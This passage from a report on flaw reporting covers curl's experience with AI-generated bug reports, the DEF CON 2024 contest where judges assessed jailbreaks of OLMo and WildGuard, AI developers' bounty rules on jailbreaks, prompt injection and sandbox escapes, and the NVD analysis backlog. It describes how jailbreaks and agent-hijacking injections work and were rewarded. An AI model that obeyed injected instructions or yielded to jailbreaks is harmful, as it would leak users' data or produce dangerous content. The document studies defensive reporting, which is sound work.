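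The slop that the team could recognise explains only a small part of the low validity rate. About 6% of curl's other reports were valid. Stenberg said that "human slop" had increased too, and that the team often suspected AI had written it but couldn't tell. By December, reports with no evident AI involvement had become significantly worse, according to *A curl 2025 review* (Stenberg, 2025).

The load was heavy for a team of seven, most of whom work on curl part-time. Eight reports came in the week before Stenberg's July post. If three or four people each spent half an hour on every report, the eight would have taken 12 to 16 hours of work, and Stenberg noted that some members might have only three hours a week for the whole project. He considered dropping the reward but doubted that this would stop the flood completely. In August, a message on curl's mailing list (2025) reported no obvious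 improvement and proposed leaving HackerOne in the autumn.

The arrival rate then rose sharply. Stenberg's later comparisons imply that curl received roughly 200 reports or more in 2025. At two a week, only about 55 would have arrived by early July, so most must have come in the second half of the year. In one week of December, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025. It also received a stream of good reports that week, some by email.

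Some reports that relied on AI were useful. Stenberg's review credits AI-powered code analysers, mainly from ZeroPath and Aisle Research, with leading to several hundred bug fixes during 2025. Other people were still submitting slop for money during the same period.

### The end of payments and the return to HackerOne

In mid-January 2026 curl received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs and took the team a good while to deal with, but none turned out to be a vulnerability. They brought the year's total to twenty, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 January 2026. He announced that curl planned to end the bounty, chiefly to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports, "AI generated or not". He hoped people would still report real vulnerabilities without payment. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of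 AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for encouraging people to make up problems in bad faith.

Payments ended on 1 February, when curl also moved its intake from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports became less frequent, although some slop reached the new inbox within days. In his weekly email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg wrote that it was too early to draw conclusions. Two weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), he wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially". He suggested that the move to GitHub might be partly responsible, or that people sending slop hadn't yet worked out where to send it.

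The curl team found GitHub unsuitable because they couldn't publish rejected reports there, label the AI-generated ones or discuss a report without the reporter seeing. On 1 March they went back to HackerOne, still without offering a reward.

By late April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that slop had stopped being a problem for curl, but that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. The share that the curl team confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, and many more of the others described real bugs. On 14 May curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. Later that month, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

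| Period | Reports | Share or number confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2020 | 112 (about 9 a month) | 5% | Yes |
| April 2020 to October 2024 | 365 (about 7 a month) | 18% | Yes |
| January to early July 2025 | About 2 a week | 5% | Yes |
| 1 to 16 January 2026 | 20 (more than 1 a day) | Not stated for the whole period | Yes |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | No |
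| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not stated | No |
| 3 to 8 August 2026 | 7 | 1 by 8 August | No |

The curl team's workload grew even though the reports improved. In the time it took curl to receive 100 reports in 2025, it received about 200 in spring 2026. If the validity rate rose from 5% to 15.5%, the team had 31 vulnerabilities to repair instead of 5. It also had to judge 169 reports that did not describe a vulnerability, up from 95, although more of these led to bug fixes.

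In May, Stenberg said that as a result he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Halfway through the release cycle, the team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce, a project record. All vulnerabilities in recent years had been of low or medium severity.

Some of the new reports came from organised searches. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working in some kind of cooperation with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and produced a list of 22 issues. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. In September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, which the team rated high severity.

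### The closure in July and the policy of October

curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), written as intake reopened, Stenberg expected that a queue of saved-up reports might arrive at once, with more duplicates than usual.

Only seven reports arrived in the week after the channel reopened, the first after 30 minutes, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026. That is close to the rate in May. At more than one a day, a normal July would have brought over thirty reports, but people seem to have held back few of these for the reopening. Perhaps they searched other projects instead. Stenberg belongs to several other security teams that stayed open, and he saw no real slowdown there. Others may have lost interest in what they had found, in which case the flaws could still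 be in the code. The figures cover only one week, so some of the missing reports may have come later.

By autumn the pressure had returned. Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, and only more serious ones go privately through HackerOne. Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. Each report still takes the same amount of work, but he hopes more people will share it.

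Stenberg also complained about a kind of report that is hard to classify as valid or invalid. AI models try combinations and sequences of curl's many options that no real application is likely to use, until something unexpected happens. Some of these findings formally count as vulnerabilities. If curl refuses to register one, the reporter can appeal, and another body may register it anyway. The validity rate thus depends partly on which reports a team accepts as valid, and Stenberg intends to refuse more of this kind.

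### What ending the payments changed

The number of reports to curl fell after the payments ended, then rose, and their quality improved. Because other things changed at the same time, curl's record doesn't show whether ending the payments improved the quality, and the higher volume doesn't show that ending them failed.

The fall in February is the best evidence that money was attracting reports. But curl left HackerOne on the same day, so it was no longer listed on a site where many people look for bounties. The number of reports also stayed low for only about a month.

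Reports increased again after curl returned to HackerOne without offering rewards. If rewards had been the main reason people reported flaws to curl, the volume should have stayed low. Either the platform itself brought in many reporters, or AI tools had made finding flaws so easy that people no longer needed to be paid, or both. The rate in May was about as high as in early January, when curl was still paying, so ending the payments was not enough to keep volume down. The rate might have been higher still with a reward.

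The disappearance of slop is harder to explain. People who wanted easy money had a reason to leave, and many probably did. But better AI models would have had a similar effect, because a careless person who asks a better model for a vulnerability is more likely to get a real one. Stenberg was already describing this improvement in his keynote at the FOSDEM conference at the start of February. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that he spoke of many poor submissions, but also of AI tools that sometimes found flaws other tools had missed.

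Better tools are the more likely cause, because other projects have seen the same trend. In April Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other maintainers had noticed it, and people from 27 other projects said they had, including Firefox, Python, Django and the Linux kernel. The end of a bounty in February can't explain the trend in all of these projects. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who hadn't seen the trend had little reason to answer. The poll also didn't separate projects that pay for reports from those that don't, so it can't isolate the effect of money.

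Because curl aims to publish every report, including the rejected ones, someone could test this more directly by checking whether the accounts that sent slop in 2025 came back after March. If the same accounts returned with better reports, the tools had improved. If new accounts replaced them, the reward had probably been attracting the wrong people. The test would miss anyone who had opened a new account in the meantime.

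Curl's record shows that a project can receive many valid reports without paying for them, at least when AI does much of the searching. Before 2025, when a good report took real effort, this was less certain, and Stenberg expected to lose some professional researchers. AI developers should be careful about copying curl if the flaws they most want to hear about still take days of skilled work to find.

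### Other programmes under pressure

Bugcrowd, the bounty platform that OpenAI uses, also reported a surge in March 2026. Such figures need care because when a platform is near capacity, its queue grows much faster than submissions do. Queue growth is therefore a poor measure of how many more reports people are sending.

Several organisations have closed or narrowed their programmes. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, and the chip maker Intel suspended theirs. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme on 1 October 2026. A suspension alone is weak evidence of overload, since a company may also stop paying for reports to save money or change suppliers. Intel's suspension should count as unexplained unless the company gives a reason. curl is a more useful case because Stenberg published the counts that led to his decision.

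### Why more reporters bring more duplicates

When more people report flaws, many of the reports can be duplicates even if every reporter is competent. Zrahia and colleagues (2024) studied Bugcrowd during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people had lost work or had more free time. More researchers took part, and duplicate submissions rose. A bounty usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, so each valid report also became less likely to earn money.

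Suppose a product has 20 flaws that people can find with current tools, and each valid report describes one of them at random. On average, 10 reports will cover about 8 different flaws, with 2 duplicates, and 40 reports will cover about 17, with 23 duplicates. Four times as many reports thus uncover about twice as many flaws and produce more than ten times as many duplicates. In reality, some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes duplicates even more common.

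AI tools probably strengthen this effect, because people who run the same few models on the same code are likely to get similar results. Stenberg noticed that curl had begun to receive duplicate reports that matched each other far more closely than human-written ones would. He advises reporters to remember that a team may already have seen the same finding seven times.

Fixing flaws leaves fewer to find, so duplicate reports should become more common as a product improves, unless developers add new flaws or tools improve. Both are happening at curl. Someone suggested to Stenberg that reports might level off within a few years, as they did after fuzzing (testing software with random inputs) arrived. He said only that the project would have to see.

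Flaws in AI models are harder to count because a jailbreak can be reworded endlessly. The number of possible reports has no obvious limit, even if they all exploit a few underlying weaknesses. A popular technique could keep producing reports for as long as it works, and most would describe the same weakness with different prompts.

### Sending one report to many developers

Forms such as FLARE-AI, which let a finder send one report to many recipients, may also increase the number of reports AI developers receive. No one has measured their effect on volume, so this is an inference from how such forms work.

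Suppose finders discover 100 flaws a month that might affect twelve developers, and each flaw affects four of them. At present a finder has to fill in a separate form for each developer, so she notifies only two whose models she has tested. The developers receive 200 valid reports in total, or about 17 each. With a shared form she sends every report to all twelve, and each developer receives 100. A team that can judge 60 reports a month would go from 28% utilisation to 167%, with no increase in the number of flaws found.

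The finder saves a lot of time. Developers also benefit, because 400 reports now reach a company whose model has the flaw, up from 200. But the twelve teams have to judge 1,200 reports instead of 200, and the validity rate falls from 100% to 33%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the flaws are and how quickly a reviewer can tell that a report does not apply to their model.

A shared form would also multiply duplicates. If three people independently find the same jailbreak and each sends it to twelve developers, they generate 36 reports of one technique. Because the form makes reporting easier, some people will also send in findings they would otherwise have kept to themselves. That helps when the finding is serious, but the form also makes it easier to report a flaw that a chatbot suggested and the sender never checked.

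Finders would add much less load if they sent reports only to developers whose models they had tested. They have little reason to do so, since testing another model may take an afternoon, while adding another recipient takes a moment.

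## Why AI flaw reports take long to judge

A reviewer can often check a report of a software crash by running the attached script. Reviewers can rarely test a report about a language model that quickly. The model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run cannot rule out the problem or show how often it occurs. The reviewer also has to know what the developer intended the model to do, decide whether the output could hurt anyone, and work out whether the fault lies in the model, in a filter or in the product built around them.

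AI developers say little in public about how their staff judge flaw reports. However, there is a detailed account of a two-day contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, where a panel judged reports on the spot.

### The DEF CON test of 2024

AI Village, a group that runs AI events at DEF CON, organised the contest, Generative Red Team 2, as a trial of flaw reporting. Participants in its first contest, a year earlier, had looked for single examples of bad behaviour. When it announced the second, AI Village pointed out that a developer can dismiss any one example as chance, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. It asked participants for sets of prompts that showed a statistical tendency, and predicted that judging such reports would mean "longer review periods with a larger backlog".

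In *To Err is AI* (2024), McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues report that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. The participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), together with WildGuard, a model that screens out harmful prompts and answers. The judges were researchers in language models, AI safety, computer security, law and other areas. They came from Ai2 and from the UL Research Institutes, which worked with Ai2 on OLMo's safety. Staff from Bugcrowd and the security start-up Dreadnode supported the judges, and volunteers helped participants discuss their reports with the panel. Participants could appeal rejections to independent experts.

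A report earned money if it showed that the model's public documentation, known as a model card, had to change. The panel asked whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card. McGregor and colleagues compare judging one report to a small peer review. The panel could not give all 200 reports that much attention, so it made quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. It sent most reports back at the first stage as insignificant, most often because the participant had given an example of a known kind of failure but no evidence of a wider pattern. The judges wrote standard replies for these cases, while later rejections usually needed an individual explanation.

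The contest software recorded every prompt and every answer, so participants could not hide attempts where the model behaved well. Spot checks still found several reports whose argument did not match the participant's own data. A developer who receives a screenshot by email has no such record to check it against, unless the reporter gives enough detail to find the conversation in the company's logs.

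McGregor and colleagues give good evidence of what judging involves, but they don't report how long it took, so their account can't be used to estimate how many reports a panel of that size could handle in a month.

### How a $50 reward brought in jailbreaks

Most participants were used to software security, where one working demonstration proves a vulnerability, and many sent in single prompts that had got past WildGuard. After half a day of judging, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the panel raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report that changed the model card. It also added a $50 tier for a single prompt that produced a violation of the card, partly to keep newcomers interested. The judges then reviewed all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, most of them for jailbreaks.

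The new $50 tier made it profitable to mass-produce jailbreaks. If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, it takes 100 attempts on average to make it fail. A participant who could make 100 attempts in an hour would earn $50 an hour, and the panel would learn only that the model sometimes fails, which it already knew. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying the $50 bounty for jailbreaks. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only with evidence of a more general failure.

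McGregor and colleagues follow one participant, a security engineer, through these changes. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his single-prompt jailbreaks, earned bounties of $50 each once they were available, and was frustrated again when the panel stopped paying them. After several conversations with the judges, he produced systematic demonstrations. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. In total he earned $2,350, nearly a third of the money paid out.

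McGregor and colleagues conclude that he would not have persisted without both the small early payments and the later, stricter rule. They recommend that developers recognise single demonstrations but limit how many they reward. The suggestion is sensible, but it rests largely on one person's experience at an event where the judges sat in the same room.

Few reports met the higher standard. If the $7,400 includes the $1,000 bonus, at most twelve of the 200 can have earned $500.

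### How many runs it takes to confirm a failure rate

Suppose a developer knows and accepts that its model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests of a certain kind, and a reporter claims the true rate is 5%. To find out which figure is right, a reviewer runs such requests and counts the harmful answers. The table shows how often three tests would lead to the wrong conclusion, assuming the answers are independent of each other.

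| Runs | Reviewer accepts the report after | Chance of accepting it if the rate is 1% | Chance of rejecting it if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 or more harmful answers | 18.2% | 35.8% |
| 100 | 3 or more | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| 181 | 5 or more | 3.6% | 4.9% |

These figures come from the binomial distribution. At a 5% failure rate, the chance that 20 runs all produce harmless answers is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a reviewer who saw nothing wrong in 20 runs could not confidently close the report. Keeping the rates of false positives and false negatives both below 5% takes 181 runs.

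A computer can produce 181 answers in minutes, but a person who spends a minute on each needs about three hours to decide which are harmful. Software can do this faster if it scores the answers reliably, but the automatic scoring tools at DEF CON were more confusing than useful. Participants also could not label answers themselves in the contest software. McGregor and colleagues call adding this function the most powerful improvement the organisers could make.

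Running one prompt 181 times measures only how often that prompt works. A claim about a whole category, such as legal questions, requires many different prompts. If the prompts are close variations of each other, they tend to fail together, so 181 of them provide less information than 181 independent ones.

The choice of which kind of request to report can also mislead. A reporter who tested 20 kinds of request, each with a true failure rate of 1%, would have about an even chance of finding at least one that passed the 181-run test for a 5% rate. If she reported only that one, her data would look convincing. A reviewer who couldn't see the other 19 experiments would have to repeat the test with new prompts to spot the problem.

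Large differences are much quicker to confirm. With the same limits on error, 11 runs are enough to distinguish a 50% failure rate from a 5% one, while distinguishing 50% from 40% takes roughly 270. This makes a high threshold attractive to a busy team, although borderline cases remain slow to judge.

### Intended behaviour, harm and cause

Once a reviewer knows how often a model produces an output, they must still decide whether the output is a flaw. The AI Incident Database includes two incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. McGregor and colleagues ask whether such harm is expected from a known failure rate or is a sign of a deeper problem. The answer depends on what the developer has said the system is for.

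OLMo's model card listed all common uses of a language model as supported. One participant, a policy researcher, argued that this included legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice. Ai2 had already ruled it out in another document, which the participants had not seen. A reviewer at a company with several usage policies could easily run into the same kind of conflict between documents.

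Benchmark scores don't settle whether a reported behavior is a flaw, because they measure how a model performed on a test, not what its developer intends people to use it for. Most developers describe their models as general-purpose and then forbid particular uses as problems appear. If they instead listed the uses they had tested and supported, as safety engineers in other fields do, a reviewer could check a report against the list. McGregor and colleagues expect the best approach to combine listing supported uses with forbidding particular ones.

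Harm can depend on who is asking. The panel found that a refusal might be wrong if the user wanted the information for a harmless purpose, but the judges could not tell a user's purpose from the text of a prompt. Harm can also depend on local law and custom. Some depictions of religious figures, for instance, are illegal or taboo in one country and welcome in another. Reviewers cannot resolve these disagreements by repeating a test.

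The cause of a flaw may also lie outside the model. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the contest's version of OLMo was easier to jailbreak than expected because of how the organisers had connected it to WildGuard. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the reports reflected this setting, directly or indirectly.

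Participants could not see how the two models were connected, so they could not identify the cause themselves. A reviewer who also didn't know about the connection might treat each successful prompt as a separate weakness of the model. A reviewer might also make the opposite mistake and blame a filter setting for something the model would do anyway. To determine whether the filter or the model is at fault, the developer's staff have to test the model with and without the filter, and someone has to know how the product's parts are connected.

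### The staff that judging requires

The DEF CON panel could call on lawyers and other specialists during the event. For some questions, such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance, the judges used reference tools and what they had studied outside computing. McGregor and colleagues think they managed to judge every report partly because the participants had similar backgrounds and mostly tried to bypass the filter. A product with millions of users would draw reports about medicine, local politics and many other subjects, some of which only a specialist could judge.

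If a review team had only one doctor, medical reports would have to wait for that doctor even while the team's security engineers were idle. McGregor and colleagues advise organisations that can't judge reports about a particular use to prohibit that use and train the model to refuse it. This would save reviewers work, but people who benefit from the use would lose it, so a developer would need a better reason than a shortage of reviewers.

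The panel spent much of its time explaining things to participants. The organisers had planned the event in three months, with little time to write instructions, so the judges in effect ran a help desk. Participants were originally expected to submit data through a programming interface, but most of the accepted reports came through a simpler web page, after discussions about what evidence would be enough. McGregor and colleagues write that the event would have failed without these conversations.

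A developer can't talk with everyone who fills in a web form, but can explain some things in advance. McGregor and colleagues suggest a report template, better instructions and a public list of accepted reports, so that reviewers don't have to explain the standard to each person separately. Written guidance alone may have a limited effect, however. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* warned before the event that a small collection of jailbreaks would not earn a bounty, but participants sent them anyway.

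### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

The three developers' main AI bounties accept a narrower range of flaws than the DEF CON panel did, and most of the flaws they accept are easier to confirm.

| Programme | Flaws covered | Evidence | Top reward | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information, evasion of account controls | Prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time | $7,500 | 6 rewarded findings at the latest available count |
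| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal biological threat information | Detailed answers to a set of harmful questions | $35,000 | No totals on the programme's page |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Harmful actions, data theft, phishing, model theft | Clear security harm, in the case of harmful actions | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | More than $430,000 paid by October 2025, including under an earlier programme |

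OpenAI opened its safety programme in March 2026 for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It mainly covers agents, which are AI products that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing websites or sending email. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, to make it leak the user's data or do something else harmful. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include clear steps for dealing with them.

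The 50% rule is simple to apply to attacks that nearly always work, but it may have exceptions. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI's detailed rules as accepting less reliable but high-impact attacks if the researcher can show that the result is not "a one-off fluke". The researcher then has to run repeated trials, and OpenAI's staff have to check them. The post argues that even this is too demanding, because an attack that works only once can still do serious damage.

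That objection to a reproducibility rule is strongest for attacks that someone can easily repeat. A prompt injection that worked 5% of the time and reached 1,000 people's agents would hijack about 50 of them. The rule is more reasonable for a flaw that depends on rare circumstances nobody can recreate, because the developer would struggle to confirm either the flaw or a fix.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful questions. It tests Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system that guards the company's models. Researchers must apply and sign an NDA, and those accepted get free access to a version of the latest model with its filters, along with the questions that a jailbreak has to answer. Anthropic's staff grade the answers on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy.

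A fixed set of questions avoids several difficulties seen at DEF CON. Everyone knows in advance what counts as harmful, reviewers can prepare model answers, and one biology expert can judge every report. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used an even simpler rule, offering $25,000 for the first single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. But a jailbreak that works on other dangerous questions and fails on one of the ten may earn little or nothing.

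Google began paying for reports of AI flaws in 2023 and built on this by opening its AI programme in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists data theft and harmful actions by an AI system among the flaws the programme covers. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems are out of scope. Yet the Effective Altruism Forum post describes Google as rewarding reports of harmful actions that result from prompt injections. Most likely, Google pays for reports of the security damage an injection causes but not of the injection itself.

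An evidence rule can also be a quick test. OpenAI's ChatGPT can run Python code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code away from OpenAI's other systems. Anyone who reports escaping the sandbox must include the output of a standard command that identifies the operating system. OpenAI publishes an example of the output from inside the sandbox, so a reviewer can reject most mistaken reports by comparing one line of text with the example. Reviewers have no similar command for checking whether a model's medical advice is dangerous.

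Since 2 November 2026, OpenAI's security programme has paid more for reports that are easy to confirm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes larger rewards and a multiplier for high-quality reports. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* puts the bonus for a reproducible demonstration at 15%. The bonus gives finders some reason to do work that OpenAI's engineers would otherwise do. But base rewards for medium to critical findings rose more than fourfold on average, which may attract many more reports, including from people who ignore the bonus.

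### What the exclusions save and which flaws they leave out

Excluding ordinary jailbreaks from a reporting channel's scope can reduce its workload more than a modest increase in staff would. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 100 reports a month, of which 80 are jailbreaks that take three hours each to judge and 20 are other flaws that take one hour each. Judging them all would take 260 hours. If a reviewer could reject each jailbreak as out of scope in five minutes, the total would fall to about 27 hours.

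Excluding some kinds of report saves time only if reviewers can recognise an excluded report by reading it. For instance, a prompt that makes a chatbot write malicious code is out of scope for OpenAI's security bounty unless it has a directly verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service. Someone may have to test the report to find out whether it does. Reporters also have to read the rules. OpenAI's page prints "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." both before and after its list of exclusions, which suggests that many people don't read the list.

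According to its security page, OpenAI directs reports that its bug bounty excludes to a form for feedback on model behaviour, because safety problems often need substantial research and are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. Google also excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems from its bounty and asks people to report them through the feedback function in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Feedback channels suit mild or common complaints, which developers can study in bulk to find patterns. They also keep excluded reports out of the bounty queue, but whoever reads the feedback then has to find the serious ones.

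Some serious flaws fit none of the bounties well. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a chemical weapon is outside the scope of Anthropic's programme on biological threats, and OpenAI rewards such findings only when it is running a suitable private campaign. A technique that works for only one dangerous question isn't universal. An injection that works a third of the time falls below OpenAI's threshold unless staff make an exception. Harmful mental-health advice usually involves no attacker or security breach.

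All of these can be reported somewhere, such as through a feedback form or to Anthropic's separate email address for jailbreaks, but there may be no one with a duty to investigate each report and respond. OpenAI considers other flaws that directly harm users case by case, but only if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Even a serious flaw might not qualify if fixing it requires retraining a model.

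Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* allow rewards for a broader range of problems. Under these rules, the risk of abuse is often inherent in a useful feature, which needs protection against large-scale misuse rather than a single repair. The programme covers products in general, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. It shows that a company can pay for reports of problems that have no simple fix, provided its reviewers have a way to judge them.

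### Why rewarded findings do not show the size of the queue

Developers more readily publish how many findings they rewarded than how many reports they received. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the launch of the safety programme in March 2026. This figure excludes reports rejected in triage.

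The public count of rewarded reports is a poor measure of demand when a channel is saturated. Suppose a team can judge 60 reports a month and one in five earns a reward. The count rises by 12 a month if 60 reports arrive. It rises by the same amount if 600 arrive and the team picks 60 at random to judge, but the other 540 join a backlog each month that the public page doesn't show. If the extra reports are mostly invalid, the count rises more slowly as the backlog grows.

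Short-term changes are no easier to interpret, because this kind of counter rises when staff approve a reward. Quinn's count of 417, a few days later, was eight higher. That would be a fast rise for this programme, but staff may have cleared a batch of old reports that week.

The safety programme's total is even harder to interpret because it is so small. When the Effective Altruism Forum post appeared, the programme had rewarded six findings, and the average reward over the previous three months was $250. The post's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Its other possible explanations are that too few researchers know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets the rules strictly to save money. A backlog of unread reports could also explain the total, as could a scope that excludes most of what people find. To choose between these explanations, an outsider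 would need to know how many reports OpenAI had received, how many it had judged and why it had rejected some of them.

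## What triage and repair capacity do to the response

After reviewers confirm a flaw, an engineer still has to repair it. Each job has its own queue, so adding reviewers can just lengthen the queue for repairs. The best evidence comes from software security, where the US government's vulnerability database ran short of analysts in 2024, and by 2026 the Linux kernel's security team and its maintainers both had more reports than they could comfortably handle.

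### Two queues in a row

Suppose a developer receives 20 reports a day and a quarter of them describe real flaws. Reviewers can judge 10 reports a day, and engineers can repair 3 flaws a day. The reviewers confirm 2.5 flaws a day, so the engineers have time to spare while unread reports pile up. The developer then doubles its triage staff, who judge all 20 reports and confirm 5 flaws a day, but the engineers still repair only 3. The table shows the results after 100 days, when the developer has received 2,000 reports, 500 of which describe real flaws.

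| | Original triage team | Doubled triage team |
|---|---|---|
| Reports not yet judged | 1,000 | 0 |
| Confirmed flaws awaiting repair | 0 | 200 |
| Flaws repaired | 250 | 300 |

Doubling the triage staff has raised the number of repairs by a fifth. When reports arrive faster than reviewers can judge them, the number of repairs a day is the smaller of v × μ₁ and μ₂, where v is the validity rate, μ₁ is triage capacity and μ₂ is repair capacity. With the original team, these two limits are equal at a validity rate of 30%. Hiring engineers doesn't increase repairs when the rate is below 30%, nor does hiring reviewers when it is above 30%. If more of the reports are valid, the bottleneck can therefore move from triage to repair without any change in staff.

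Extra reviewers can still be worth paying for when engineers are the bottleneck, because they find the severe flaws that engineers should repair first. If one real flaw in twenty is severe, 25 severe flaws arrive in the 100 days. The original team reads reports in order of arrival and leaves about half of those 25 unread. The larger team finds all 25, so the engineers can repair them before anything else. Repairs of severe flaws double, although total repairs rise by only a fifth.

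Slow repair also adds to triage work, because other people can keep finding and reporting a flaw until it's fixed. Hiring engineers to fix flaws faster can therefore shorten the reviewers' queue. If someone new reports an open flaw every 2 days on average, a flaw that takes 4 days to fix gets 2 duplicate reports, and one that takes 40 days gets 20.

### The National Vulnerability Database

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a public catalogue of software and hardware vulnerabilities run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its entries come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each vulnerability an identifier. NIST automatically copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Contract analysts then add a severity score, the type of weakness, references and a machine-readable list of affected products. NIST calls this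 enrichment. The analysts do only part of a triage team's job, because someone else has already accepted the vulnerability as real and they don't have to reproduce it. Their work should therefore be quicker than judging a jailbreak.

The analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when their contract lapsed. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the lapse to 2021, when a larger company bought the contractor. NIST could renew the contract only with a small business, and its managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a new supplier. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, also did not renew its support, which had been nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the NVD's funding. Analysis practically stopped, and NIST's leadership took more than a month to transfer money for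 a new contract.

NIST's *NVD Program Announcement* (2024) attributed the backlog in the National Vulnerability Database to several factors, including growth in software and "a change in interagency support". On 29 May, NIST's *NVD News* (2024) announced a new contract and said the agency expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year, four months later. The contract went to Analygence, a Maryland company, for $865,657, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

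The deadline was unrealistic from the start. About 13,000 records were waiting at the beginning of June, and the Office of Inspector General calculated that analysts would have to process 6,200 a month to clear them in time. They have never processed more than 5,000 a month. The office estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have processed only about 5,300. The required rate implies that about 2,950 new records were arriving each month, so a full team would have reduced the backlog by about 2,350 a month and taken about five and a half months to clear it.

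NIST did not have a full team. The new analysts weren't all trained until November, and they also had other tasks, such as answering emails. NVD manager Brewer later described "a long period of onboarding a whole new team" at a conference covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges*. A graph in the talk showed almost no records processed between March and May 2024, and well under 2,000 a month in early summer.

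*It's September 30. Do you know where your CVE backlog is?* (2024), a post on the energy industry site Energy Central, reported 18,358 unanalysed 2024 records shortly before the deadline. In November NIST conceded that its estimate had been "optimistic", but said that a full team was now addressing all new records as they came in. The agency's own statistics did not fit that claim, since 1,136 records arrived that week and analysts finished 510, according to the blog post *On November 13, NIST NVD finally admitted the obvious*.

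| Date | Records waiting | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Start of June 2024 | About 13,000 | Office of Inspector General |
| 21 September 2024 | 18,358 (2024 records only) | Energy Central |
| Mid-November 2024 | 19,860 | *On November 13* |
| End of 2025 | Over 27,000 | Office of Inspector General |

NIST (2026) reported that the analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The backlog still grew by roughly 7,000, which suggests that about 49,000 records arrived.

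On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every record in its vulnerability database. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the three groups that analysts now prioritise: vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in critical software such as operating systems, web browsers and backup tools. The rest stay in the database without analysis unless someone emails a request and an analyst has time for it.

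NIST also moved the backlogged records published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This made the official queue much shorter, although nobody had analysed the records that left it.

### What users lost and what took its place

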